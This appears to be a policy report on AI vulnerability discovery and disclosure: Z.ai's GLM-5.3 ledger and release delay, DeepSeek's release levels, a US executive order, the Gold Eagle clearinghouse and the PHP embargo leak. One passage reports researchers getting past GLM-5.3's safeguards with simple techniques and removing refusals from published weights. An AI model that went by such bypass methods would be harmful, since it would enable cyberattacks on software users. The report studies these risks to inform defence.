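A developer can also leave a model's skills intact and help maintainers fix the flaws it would find. Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3. It worked with Chinese security teams to test its system on real open-source projects. When it announced the model on 14 August, it also opened the Security Disclosure Ledger, a public register of the results.

On 18 August the ledger listed 2,436 findings, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. They covered 269 projects, including Apache projects and parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai's partners had submitted many of the findings, including 1,364 (56 percent) from Clouditera Security and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University.

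Z.ai said that experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The review should have removed many false alarms, but outsiders cannot check findings that are still secret. It is also unclear how serious the findings were, because noze classes 1,097 as critical or high, while My Big Plunge describes the same 1,097 as medium to high.

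Z.ai sent its warnings to the maintainers of the affected software. The companies and hospitals that use the software would normally learn of a flaw only when a patch came out. Z.ai was still notifying projects when it announced the model, and it planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. A project notified on the day of the announcement would have only those two weeks before anyone could download the model and run the same search. Some maintainers must have had longer, since 53 findings were already public at the announcement.

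Two weeks is too short for most repairs. Even the quick repair of Linux's file-sharing server took 17 days, so it would have come three days late. If a repair took the full 90 days that disclosure policies usually allow, attackers with GLM-5.3 would have about 76 days to find the flaw before a patch existed.

A developer could give maintainers more time by publishing the weights only after they had repaired a certain share of the serious flaws. But the backlog of repairs might delay the model for many months, and one neglected project could delay the release for everyone. A fixed delay of 90 days would be simpler and would match a deadline that maintainers already know.

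Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities using GLM-5.3, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports. The service let projects outside the 269 look for their own flaws without running a very large model. A small project would still have needed to hear about it and find someone to deal with the results.

Early warning probably has the most lasting benefit of the measures an open-weight developer can take, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses later. The main drawback is that it adds work for maintainers, who were also dealing with Anthropic's reports.

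### Two weeks without the weights

The delay also gave Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners during those two weeks. It calls the delay a temporary guardrail, unlike the lasting restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable cyber models.

Accounts differ on who else could use GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes a limited release to trusted partners, while My Big Plunge says the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and its API, which lets other programs use the model. If ordinary customers had access, some attackers could have started using it on the same day as defenders, though Z.ai could still have closed the attackers' accounts.

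The new safeguards do not seem to have been strong. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison, but their result fits what Kumari reports about the edited weights. Attackers can remove even good refusals from a published model, so the two weeks probably helped maintainers more than the people improving the safeguards.

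A short delay can help with repairs if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. In the earlier example with a four-month lag and a 90-day repair, an extra two weeks would extend the patch window from 30 days to 44, which is still too short for many organisations.

Delaying a release protects much less against flaws that are already public. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A two-week delay does little to protect users who take longer than that to install the patches.

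### When Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep the weights

Alibaba went further and announced the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It can therefore apply the same controls to the full version as Anthropic and OpenAI apply to their closed models. Withholding the weights is the most reliable of the measures, provided nobody steals them. China's draft export ban may have influenced the decision, and a company can also make more money from a model that customers have to rent, so the decision does not necessarily show that Alibaba considered the model too dangerous to publish.

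DeepSeek has published no such decision about a particular model, but on 3 December 2026 it set out conditions under which it might keep weights private, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will assess each area separately, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict rules because of its cyber ability. It will also decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights.

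The policy has three levels, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out as follows:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict risk reduction, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
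| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and DeepSeek documents it internally |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after precautions. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot have tried the same measures.

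DeepSeek plans to switch off its online service's protections when it tests models that it may publish. This is better than testing only the chatbot, but it falls short of OpenAI's test of gpt-oss unless DeepSeek also retrains the models as an attacker might.

DeepSeek makes these decisions itself. Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee must approve an L2 release, while Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* says cybersecurity experts will judge the level of risk and whether to publish. Both could be true if the experts advise and the committee decides. None of these accounts mentions an outside reviewer. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

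Outsiders have little information about how DeepSeek tests its models for safety. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation released with its V3.2 model in December 2025 did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some privately. Earlier that year, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Not publishing safety results was common in China. Actualno cites an analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis that found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, or about 31 models.

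The levels are also flawed because DeepSeek defines them by what other companies have released. Suppose it used ExploitBench and had a model that scored 50 percent. In late July, when Kimi K3's 32 percent was the best open-weight score in Z.ai's table, the model would have been L2 and needed approval. By September, GLM-5.3 had reached 54 percent, so the same model would have been L1. Neither the model nor the vulnerable software would have changed, but DeepSeek could publish with fewer checks because Z.ai had already released a higher-scoring model.

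A good argument for this rule is that a model weaker than GLM-5.3 gives most attackers little they don't already have. The danger is that several developers could each wait for another to raise the limit. To guard against such gradual increases, OpenAI advised developers in 2025 to consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

L3 may also rarely apply. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed models in cyber ability, and a model that trails them cannot be L3 in that area. By the time DeepSeek matches the closed models of December 2026, the best closed models will probably have improved, and its new model will be L2. How strict the policy is therefore depends mostly on how often the company refuses to release an L2 model, and it has not yet reported such a decision.

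Withholding weights harms defenders more than the other measures do. Companies that must keep sensitive data on their own machines could not use a DeepSeek model available only online. Inc. Russia suggests that they could use open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others instead, but Alibaba has withheld its flagship and Moonshot has cut back the offensive skills of its newest model. Defenders can still run GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, which would be enough for an investigation like Hugging Face's, but they would be at a disadvantage against attackers who had stolen a stronger closed model or obtained a stronger model from a less cautious developer.

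## How national programmes bring AI developers in

DeepSeek makes its publication decisions alone, while in the United States, Executive Order 14409 invites developers to work with the government voluntarily. A developer can help repair flaws that its models find, let the government test a model before release, or supply models to defenders such as hospitals and banks. Officials often say that AI companies are "taking part" without specifying which of these they mean, though publishing a model's weights affects each one differently.

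| Role | What the developer provides | What changes if it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Reports of flaws, proposed patches, engineers' time | Little, if maintainers fix the flaws before publication |
| Testing | Early access to an unreleased model | Tests carried out after publication cannot delay the release |
| Supply | A model for defenders to use | Attackers get the model on the same day, and the developer can't withdraw it |

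Z.ai took on the repair role when it sent its findings to 269 software projects before releasing GLM-5.3. It also supplied a model to a defender, Hugging Face, which could download GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's involvement. Z.ai didn't need an agreement with a government for either.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It covers the three roles in separate places.

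Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm software flaws, prioritise repairs, help distribute patches, and coordinate searches so that participants don't all scan the same code. The AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The section doesn't distinguish between open and closed developers, so Meta could join on the same terms as Anthropic.

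In Section 2(c), Trump told the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools. These can include "covered frontier models" where appropriate.

Section 3 covers testing and had a 60-day deadline. Under Section 3(a), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a particular model exceeds that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. A developer cannot run a classified benchmark itself, which is presumably why Section 3(b) lets it ask for a decision while the model is still under development.

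Section 3(b) also lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property. The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together, to help strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. This protection covers "publication" and "distribution" as well as development and release, so it includes open weights. But it limits only Section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used other powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Open-weight developers would therefore be unwise to treat Section 3(c) as general protection from government restrictions.

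Senator Mark Warner objected that a voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk and said he had seen a stronger draft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change from the earlier draft was to shorten the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

### Where publication fits in the timetable

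The 30 days in Section 3(b) end when a developer gives the model to trusted partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no date for general release. This suits a company like Anthropic, which already had a partner stage for Mythos Preview.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on 31 March. The government can examine the model during March, and the partners can then start repairing their software before the public gets access. An open developer that plans to publish its weights on 31 March could also give the government access for a month, but hospitals and attackers would then get the model at the same time. The government would have had time to search its own systems for vulnerabilities and perhaps to warn some maintainers, but there would be no partner stage, so there would be no partners to select.

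An open developer could add the missing partner stage by offering the model as a service to chosen defenders before publishing the weights. If the government took 30 days and the partners 90, the weights would come out 120 days after the model was ready. A developer four months behind the best closed models would be about eight months behind when it published, and a competitor might have released something similar in the meantime. Z.ai accepted a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, which suggests that a short partner stage is commercially possible but is little evidence of whether a long one would be.

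### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Gold Eagle opened 12 days after the deadline in the order. The Treasury manages it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, helped build the platform.

Descriptions of the workflow changed over the summer. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone would be able to submit flaws through VINCE, a website on which people who find flaws can deal with the makers of the software. A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle as separate software that sorts reports before they reach VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). CISA's description is later and more specific, so the process probably works like this:

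1. A participant submits a flaw that an AI model has found.
2. Gold Eagle checks the report and compares it with others to remove duplicates.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center work with the software's maintainers on a repair, under an embargo.
5. The clearinghouse passes the patch and advice on its urgency to the agencies and companies that use the software.

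Much of this is older than Gold Eagle. The National Law Review points out that the CERT Coordination Center has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and has used VINCE since 2020. Gold Eagle adds the sorting at the start and tries to stop participants from scanning the same code. CISA still wants people to report flaws found by traditional means directly through VINCE.

Closed models such as Mythos are to help with the search, so their developers have a role in supplying Gold Eagle as well as in repair. The administration has not described a similar role for open-weight models, although its engineers could run one without asking permission.

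### Who has joined

The White House declined to name Gold Eagle's members when it announced the programme. Anthropic has said it will take part and has promised federal officials early access to its threat reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the US clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities includes open-weight AI developers. Reuters reported that Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, included them, but the White House statement mentions only partners from open-source software. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* likewise refers to providers of open-source software.

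Reuters paraphrased Cairncross. Cybersecurity Dive quoted him calling open-source developers "important partners" at a briefing on the day of the launch, and reported that he described their code as essential to American life. That description fits the volunteers who maintain Linux or PHP much better than it fits a company that publishes model weights. He may have talked about both groups, or Reuters may have mistaken a remark about software for one about AI models.

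Gold Eagle seems to work with maintainers of open-source software and may also work with open-weight AI developers. No such developer appears to have confirmed its membership, and Reuters did not report that Nvidia, Meta or Reflection had joined. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that Trump has since fired Cairncross and that Kirsten Davies, a former head of cybersecurity at Unilever, replaced him as director, so she will decide what to do with any promise he made to open developers.

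### Whether sorting reports leads to more repairs

Many security practitioners think Gold Eagle addresses the wrong problem, since coordination does not add engineers to make repairs. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs to make than it could finish. CISA keeps a catalogue of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, each with a deadline for federal agencies to fix it, and Krell says the agencies are missing those deadlines.

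He is right that finding more flaws will not help a team with a full queue, but sorting reports can help even if nobody hires another engineer. The project in the earlier example had 300 reports waiting and repaired five a day, so its queue was 60 days long. If a third of the reports are duplicates and Gold Eagle removes them before they arrive, the wait falls to 40 days. If it also identifies one flaw as urgent and the maintainers deal with it first, that flaw hardly waits, and its patch window grows by almost 60 days.

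This benefit shrinks if many reports are duplicates or exaggerated. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about false reports were probably a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Anthropic's figures partly support him, since outside reviewers confirmed that most of the flaws its model reported were real. But only 62 percent of the findings the model rated as serious turned out to be serious. At that rate, about 114 of 300 "serious" reports would deserve lower priority, so severity ratings are still worth checking.

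Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central ranking of flaws would not suit every organisation, because a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to patch in different orders. She points out that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on prioritising updates vary with the organisation applying them. A clearinghouse can still tell all three organisations which flaws attackers are already using, and the government may know this before anyone else. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

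Sorting the reports also requires people. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center cannot afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months in VINCE before anyone looked at them. The backlog would then move from the maintainers to the government. The institute plans to use AI to analyse and rank the reports, which should reduce the work, but analysts would still have to negotiate with the maintainers.

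CISA has answered part of this criticism. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA has also revised its guidance on repair times, which now range from three days for the most dangerous flaws to 60 days for lesser ones. An agency that met the three-day deadline would be safe even with a patch window of 30 days. But CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies and generally do not apply to the private companies that run most hospitals and power grids.

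### Reasons to stay outside

Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants. Moussouris points out that other security researchers will keep choosing what to scan and reporting to maintainers directly. Z.ai's search in August, for example, covered code that American companies may well have been scanning at the same time. Moussouris thinks a more realistic goal would be to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

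Companies can also coordinate repairs through private programmes. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, while IBM and Red Hat offer Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in". CISA responds that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Lorenc, who runs one of the alternatives, expects something like a flowchart to emerge, showing anyone who finds a flaw whom to notify and in what order. Under that arrangement, Gold Eagle would handle the flaws that need a national response, and Akrites or Athena would handle many of the rest.

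Legal risk may keep some companies away. Shane Barney, a former federal agency security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that there was little detail about how the government would protect a company that volunteered information. A company is most exposed when it reports a flaw that has no fix yet.

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits companies' liability when they share information about threats and defences. In February Congress renewed it only until 30 September 2026. A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal, according to The Record. If the law lapses, companies have to rely on whatever protection they can negotiate by contract. Wiley's lawyers advised them in early September to look into this. A small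 open developer without a legal department would probably find negotiating this protection harder than Anthropic would.

A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for hackers. Moussouris says an attacker could break into it instead of a thousand organisations. The administration has some answers, but they don't guarantee that the store itself is secure. The Software Engineering Institute must stay independent and generally may not compete with private industry, which makes companies more willing to give it confidential information. In July, officials were still building a way to share the flaws with participants without leaks.

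In November, intruders reached a limited part of the systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Neither Cybernews nor FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* connects that breach with Gold Eagle, which may run on separate machines. But a company deciding whether to hand over a list of its unpatched flaws would reasonably ask the Treasury about the breach.

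The choice of the Treasury was controversial from the start. Moussouris said it lacked both experience of coordinating vulnerabilities and the relationships with researchers that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center had built over decades. When a congressman asked why CISA was not in charge, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, answered that attackers used AI mainly for financial gain and that the two departments were working together. That is a reason to involve the Treasury in protecting banks, but a weaker one for having it coordinate repairs to hospital software. The Treasury's inexperience may matter less in practice, because CISA helps to run the clearinghouse and the CERT Coordination Center handles the disclosures.

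### Gold Eagle's record

Moussouris advised the government to measure repair rates and patching times before the clearinghouse started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. The White House said on the first day that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. The agencies do not seem to have published any figures since then on how many reports it has received, how many were duplicates or how many flaws its participants have repaired. It may be working well, but there is no public evidence of that.

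A major case in October gives some idea of how coordination was working by then. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. One researcher found one of the flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI says it spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers, Wiz, Cloudflare and others so that protections were ready before the announcement.

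The maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. The same day, the FBI recommended that operators take their websites offline if they could not update immediately, according to the Associated Press' *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026). Parts of the Finnish government's website were offline during the work. Code showing how to exploit the flaws had already begun to circulate.

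OpenAI said that it and its partners had brought in CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The article does not mention the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, though the clearinghouse may have played an unannounced part, since CISA helps to run it. But a private company seems to have led the response, with the government joining in and then warning the public. OpenAI also proposed a broader framework for coordinated disclosure that would include maintainers, AI developers and government agencies. That is close to what Gold Eagle is supposed to be, so OpenAI evidently thought the existing arrangements were not enough.

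The PHP case suggests that an open developer can help with repairs without joining Gold Eagle, provided it finds real flaws, keeps them confidential for two months and knows whom to contact.

### The exemption of August 2026

The administration treated testing separately. On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, White House officials met staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI to discuss the voluntary testing framework. The officials said the framework would not cover open-weight models. The framework's text was unpublished, and everything known about the exemption comes from anonymous accounts of the meeting or the policy.

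News reports agree that the White House's AI vetting plan would exempt open-weight models, but they differ on whose models the exemption covers. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* gives American examples, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the exempt models as those of Chinese rivals. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, write that the framework would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

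The three reports are compatible if the exemption covers open-weight models from any country. That is the most likely reading, because all three refer to open-weight models as a group at some point. An exemption for Chinese models alone would have been odd, since Chinese developers were already unlikely to submit unreleased models to the NSA.

It is less clear when a model counts as open-weight. Moonshot and Z.ai each announced a model up to two weeks before its weights were due. An American company that did the same would briefly have a closed model. If the exemption depended on the company's plans, the company could skip the tests by promising to publish the weights. If it depended on whether the weights were already public, the company could take part in the tests before publishing them, when the results would be most useful.

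The officials' reasons are not public either. They may have considered open-weight models too weak to matter. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models were not yet as capable as the top American ones, and in early August this was true of cyber work. But ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. If capability was the reason for the exemption, that reason had become much weaker by the end of the month.

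The administration also wanted to help American open developers compete. At a security conference that week, Cairncross said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that the administration was interested in supporting it. He argued that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That argument is hard to apply to the tests, which were voluntary, so an open developer could have declined them without an exemption.

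For the same reason, the exemption has a limited effect. An American open-weight developer can still ask the government for advice. CAISI has examined GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 without needing the framework, and the NSA could run its classified benchmark on any model it can download. But the government loses a regular way to see an American open-weight model before publication, the only time a bad result could change the decision to publish.

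The exemption disappointed those who wanted compulsory testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting, asking him to work with Congress on a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. They warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable. Bessent had proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give AI companies a large say.

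### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, 2026) describes a commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, make the open models that Reuters had named as exempt in August. The exemption covers models and the accord covers companies, so both can apply at once. Meta could publish a new model without offering it to the NSA and still have to show an auditor how it reached the decision. The audit might be useful if it examines whether the company tested what an attacker could do by retraining the model, but it would add little if it only checks that the company followed its own procedures.

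The accord has no provision for companies to submit models to the government, so it does not reverse the August exemption. The developers that matter most to the capability lag, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign it, and neither did Reflection.

### Three other ways to involve open developers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that automatically find and patch software flaws, which ended in August 2025. As a condition of taking part, finalists had to publish their systems, so software maintainers could use them without applying for access. But the finalists mainly published the software around the model, and several relied on closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The contest shows that a government can pay for open defensive tools, but it did not require anyone to publish the weights of a highly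 capable model.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests open-weight models whether or not their developers have joined a programme. It usually tests models that are already public, which helps defenders understand what attackers now have. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was better timed, because it appeared four days before the planned release of the weights. Four days is too short to repair much software. Moonshot could have postponed the release in response to the results, but the institute had no power to make it do so.

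The European Union relies on legal duties. Its AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model against misuse, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that put such models on the European market.

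The American framework exempts open-weight models however capable they are, while the European law removes most of their privileges above a threshold of computing power. The European law does not require approval before release, so a developer that misjudges the risk can still publish a dangerous model. The NSA's benchmark measures cyber ability directly, so a smaller model trained intensively on security tasks could exceed the American threshold and stay below the European one, although the Commission could still designate it individually.

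## Whether an open developer can be a reliable partner

Outside the European Union, most of what an AI developer does for a national cybersecurity programme is voluntary, so the other participants have to judge whether it will keep its promises. A commitment is credible if the developer can keep it and has reason to, and if others can check whether it did. A company may promise to withdraw a dangerous model, but it can't do so once thousands of people have copied the weights. It may promise to delay a release, and be able to, but release the model anyway because a competitor is about to publish. If outsiders can't check whether a company kept a promise, it faces few consequences for breaking it.

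A programme might ask an open developer to keep reported flaws secret, share the flaws its own models find, delay a release on request and help trace misuse.

### What publication does to each promise

A company that publishes its models can still keep other information confidential. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and belongs to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*. Anthropic was therefore willing to include an open developer in a restricted programme.

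Publishing a model's weights can still weaken secrecy indirectly. If the model was trained on flaws that are under embargo, users may be able to extract them. The developer can prevent this by leaving those findings out of the training data. If the model itself found the flaws, it is harder to stop people from using it to repeat the search. Z.ai could keep every finding it made with GLM-5.3 confidential and still, by releasing the weights, give attackers a tool for finding the same flaws, so its promise of secrecy gave more protection the longer it held the weights back.

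Sharing findings is easier, because reporting flaws in someone else's code doesn't depend on who holds the weights. Developers also like the publicity. Outsiders can count the reports a developer sends but not the findings it withholds, whether the developer is open or closed.

An open developer has full control over a delay until it publishes the model's weights. Anyone can check when the weights were published, but not when the model was ready. After publication, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so a government that wants a delay has to ask for it before knowing how people will use the model.

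The promise to trace misuse is weak because the developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, favours open weights but concedes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that modified versions can be hard to trace. A developer can still hand over records from any service it runs, and perhaps help investigators recognise its model on a seized server.

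### How the PHP embargo broke down

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, known as php2shell, show how promises of secrecy fail. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that the security company Calif found them in August through OpenAI's Patch the Planet. The secret therefore started in a closed developer's programme. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, planned to publish the fixes on 22 October.

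| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the security company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the same problem that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on Hacker News and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming fixes and moves them forward to 21 October |
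| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several new exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions of PHP |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |

The times on 20 October come from the foundation's account, as summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Amazon's observations come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon does not know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them by then, or the attacker may have found them independently.

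Chainguard's decision to release early caused the most argument. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says other companies in the group had confirmed exploits in use, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had reported only attempts to probe and exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard acted without consulting the PHP team. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann because Chainguard gained about six hours on distributors who had kept to the embargo and were still preparing their own versions.

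Amazon's evidence partly supports Lorenc, since attackers were sending exploits several hours before Chainguard published, though it is unclear whether those exploits would have worked on a real server. Chainguard's release also let attackers compare the repaired program with the old one and work out the flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* points out that a rule blocking the attack across a large network carries a similar risk, because attackers can test which requests it stops. Fastly, which sells website protection, accuses another vendor, which it does not name, of deploying such a rule early.

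The participants evidently disagreed about what evidence would end the embargo and who would decide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the PHP team reserved the right in its bulletin to release early if there was "evidence of active exploitation". That phrase could include failed attempts or mean only successful break-ins.

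The leak did less damage than people feared. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. To take control of a server, an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on it. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have done far more damage.

Nobody in this sequence broke the embargo by publishing model weights, but open-weight models could make later embargoes harder to keep. Lorenc says Chainguard found the problem with a basic prompt to a frontier AI model, after hearing little more than the name of the software. Once an open-weight model can do the same, anyone who hears such a rumour will be able to search for the problem privately, whether or not the model's developer belongs to the group.

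### Why more members mean more leaks

According to Adermann, close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo. They needed time to prepare fixes for their customers, but any of them could have leaked the secret.

Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in any week. If 100 members know a secret for eight weeks, the chance of at least one leak is about 55 percent. If only the five organisations writing the fix know at first and the other 95 join for the last week, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Adding one more company in the last week would then raise the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whether or not that company publishes models.

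Telling people late probably helps less than this, because the risk varies from week to week. Calif's video and Chainguard's release both came when the participants were preparing to publish. But keeping the first group small would at least reduce the risk during the weeks when no fix exists.

Members use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels dating from 1999, to tell each other how widely information may be shared. Red restricts it to named recipients, and amber to an organisation and those clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within a trusted community, and clear allows anyone to share it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* stresses that the protocol works only because participants want it to. Information labelled amber and sent to 100 companies could still reach thousands of people.

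Some members also gain by disclosing a flaw first. According to Hackaday, a few companies with early notice of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, advertised that they were already safe while Linux distributions were unprepared. The usual penalty for a leak is losing future early warnings, which is a weaker deterrent for a company whose model can find many of the same flaws.

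### Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and Ai2

Nvidia is probably the easiest open developer to bring into a programme. It has a security team and long experience fixing flaws in its own products, and a reputation for leaking would hurt its chip sales to governments and banks. It also earns far more from chips than from Nemotron, so it could afford to delay a model. The delay might have to cover more than the weights, because Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the company's open models as shipping with their datasets and training techniques.

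Meta is in a similar position because it earns most of its revenue from advertising and has its own products to protect. Size does not guarantee that either company will agree to a delay. Both argue publicly for open models and might resist a request that could become a precedent for regulation.

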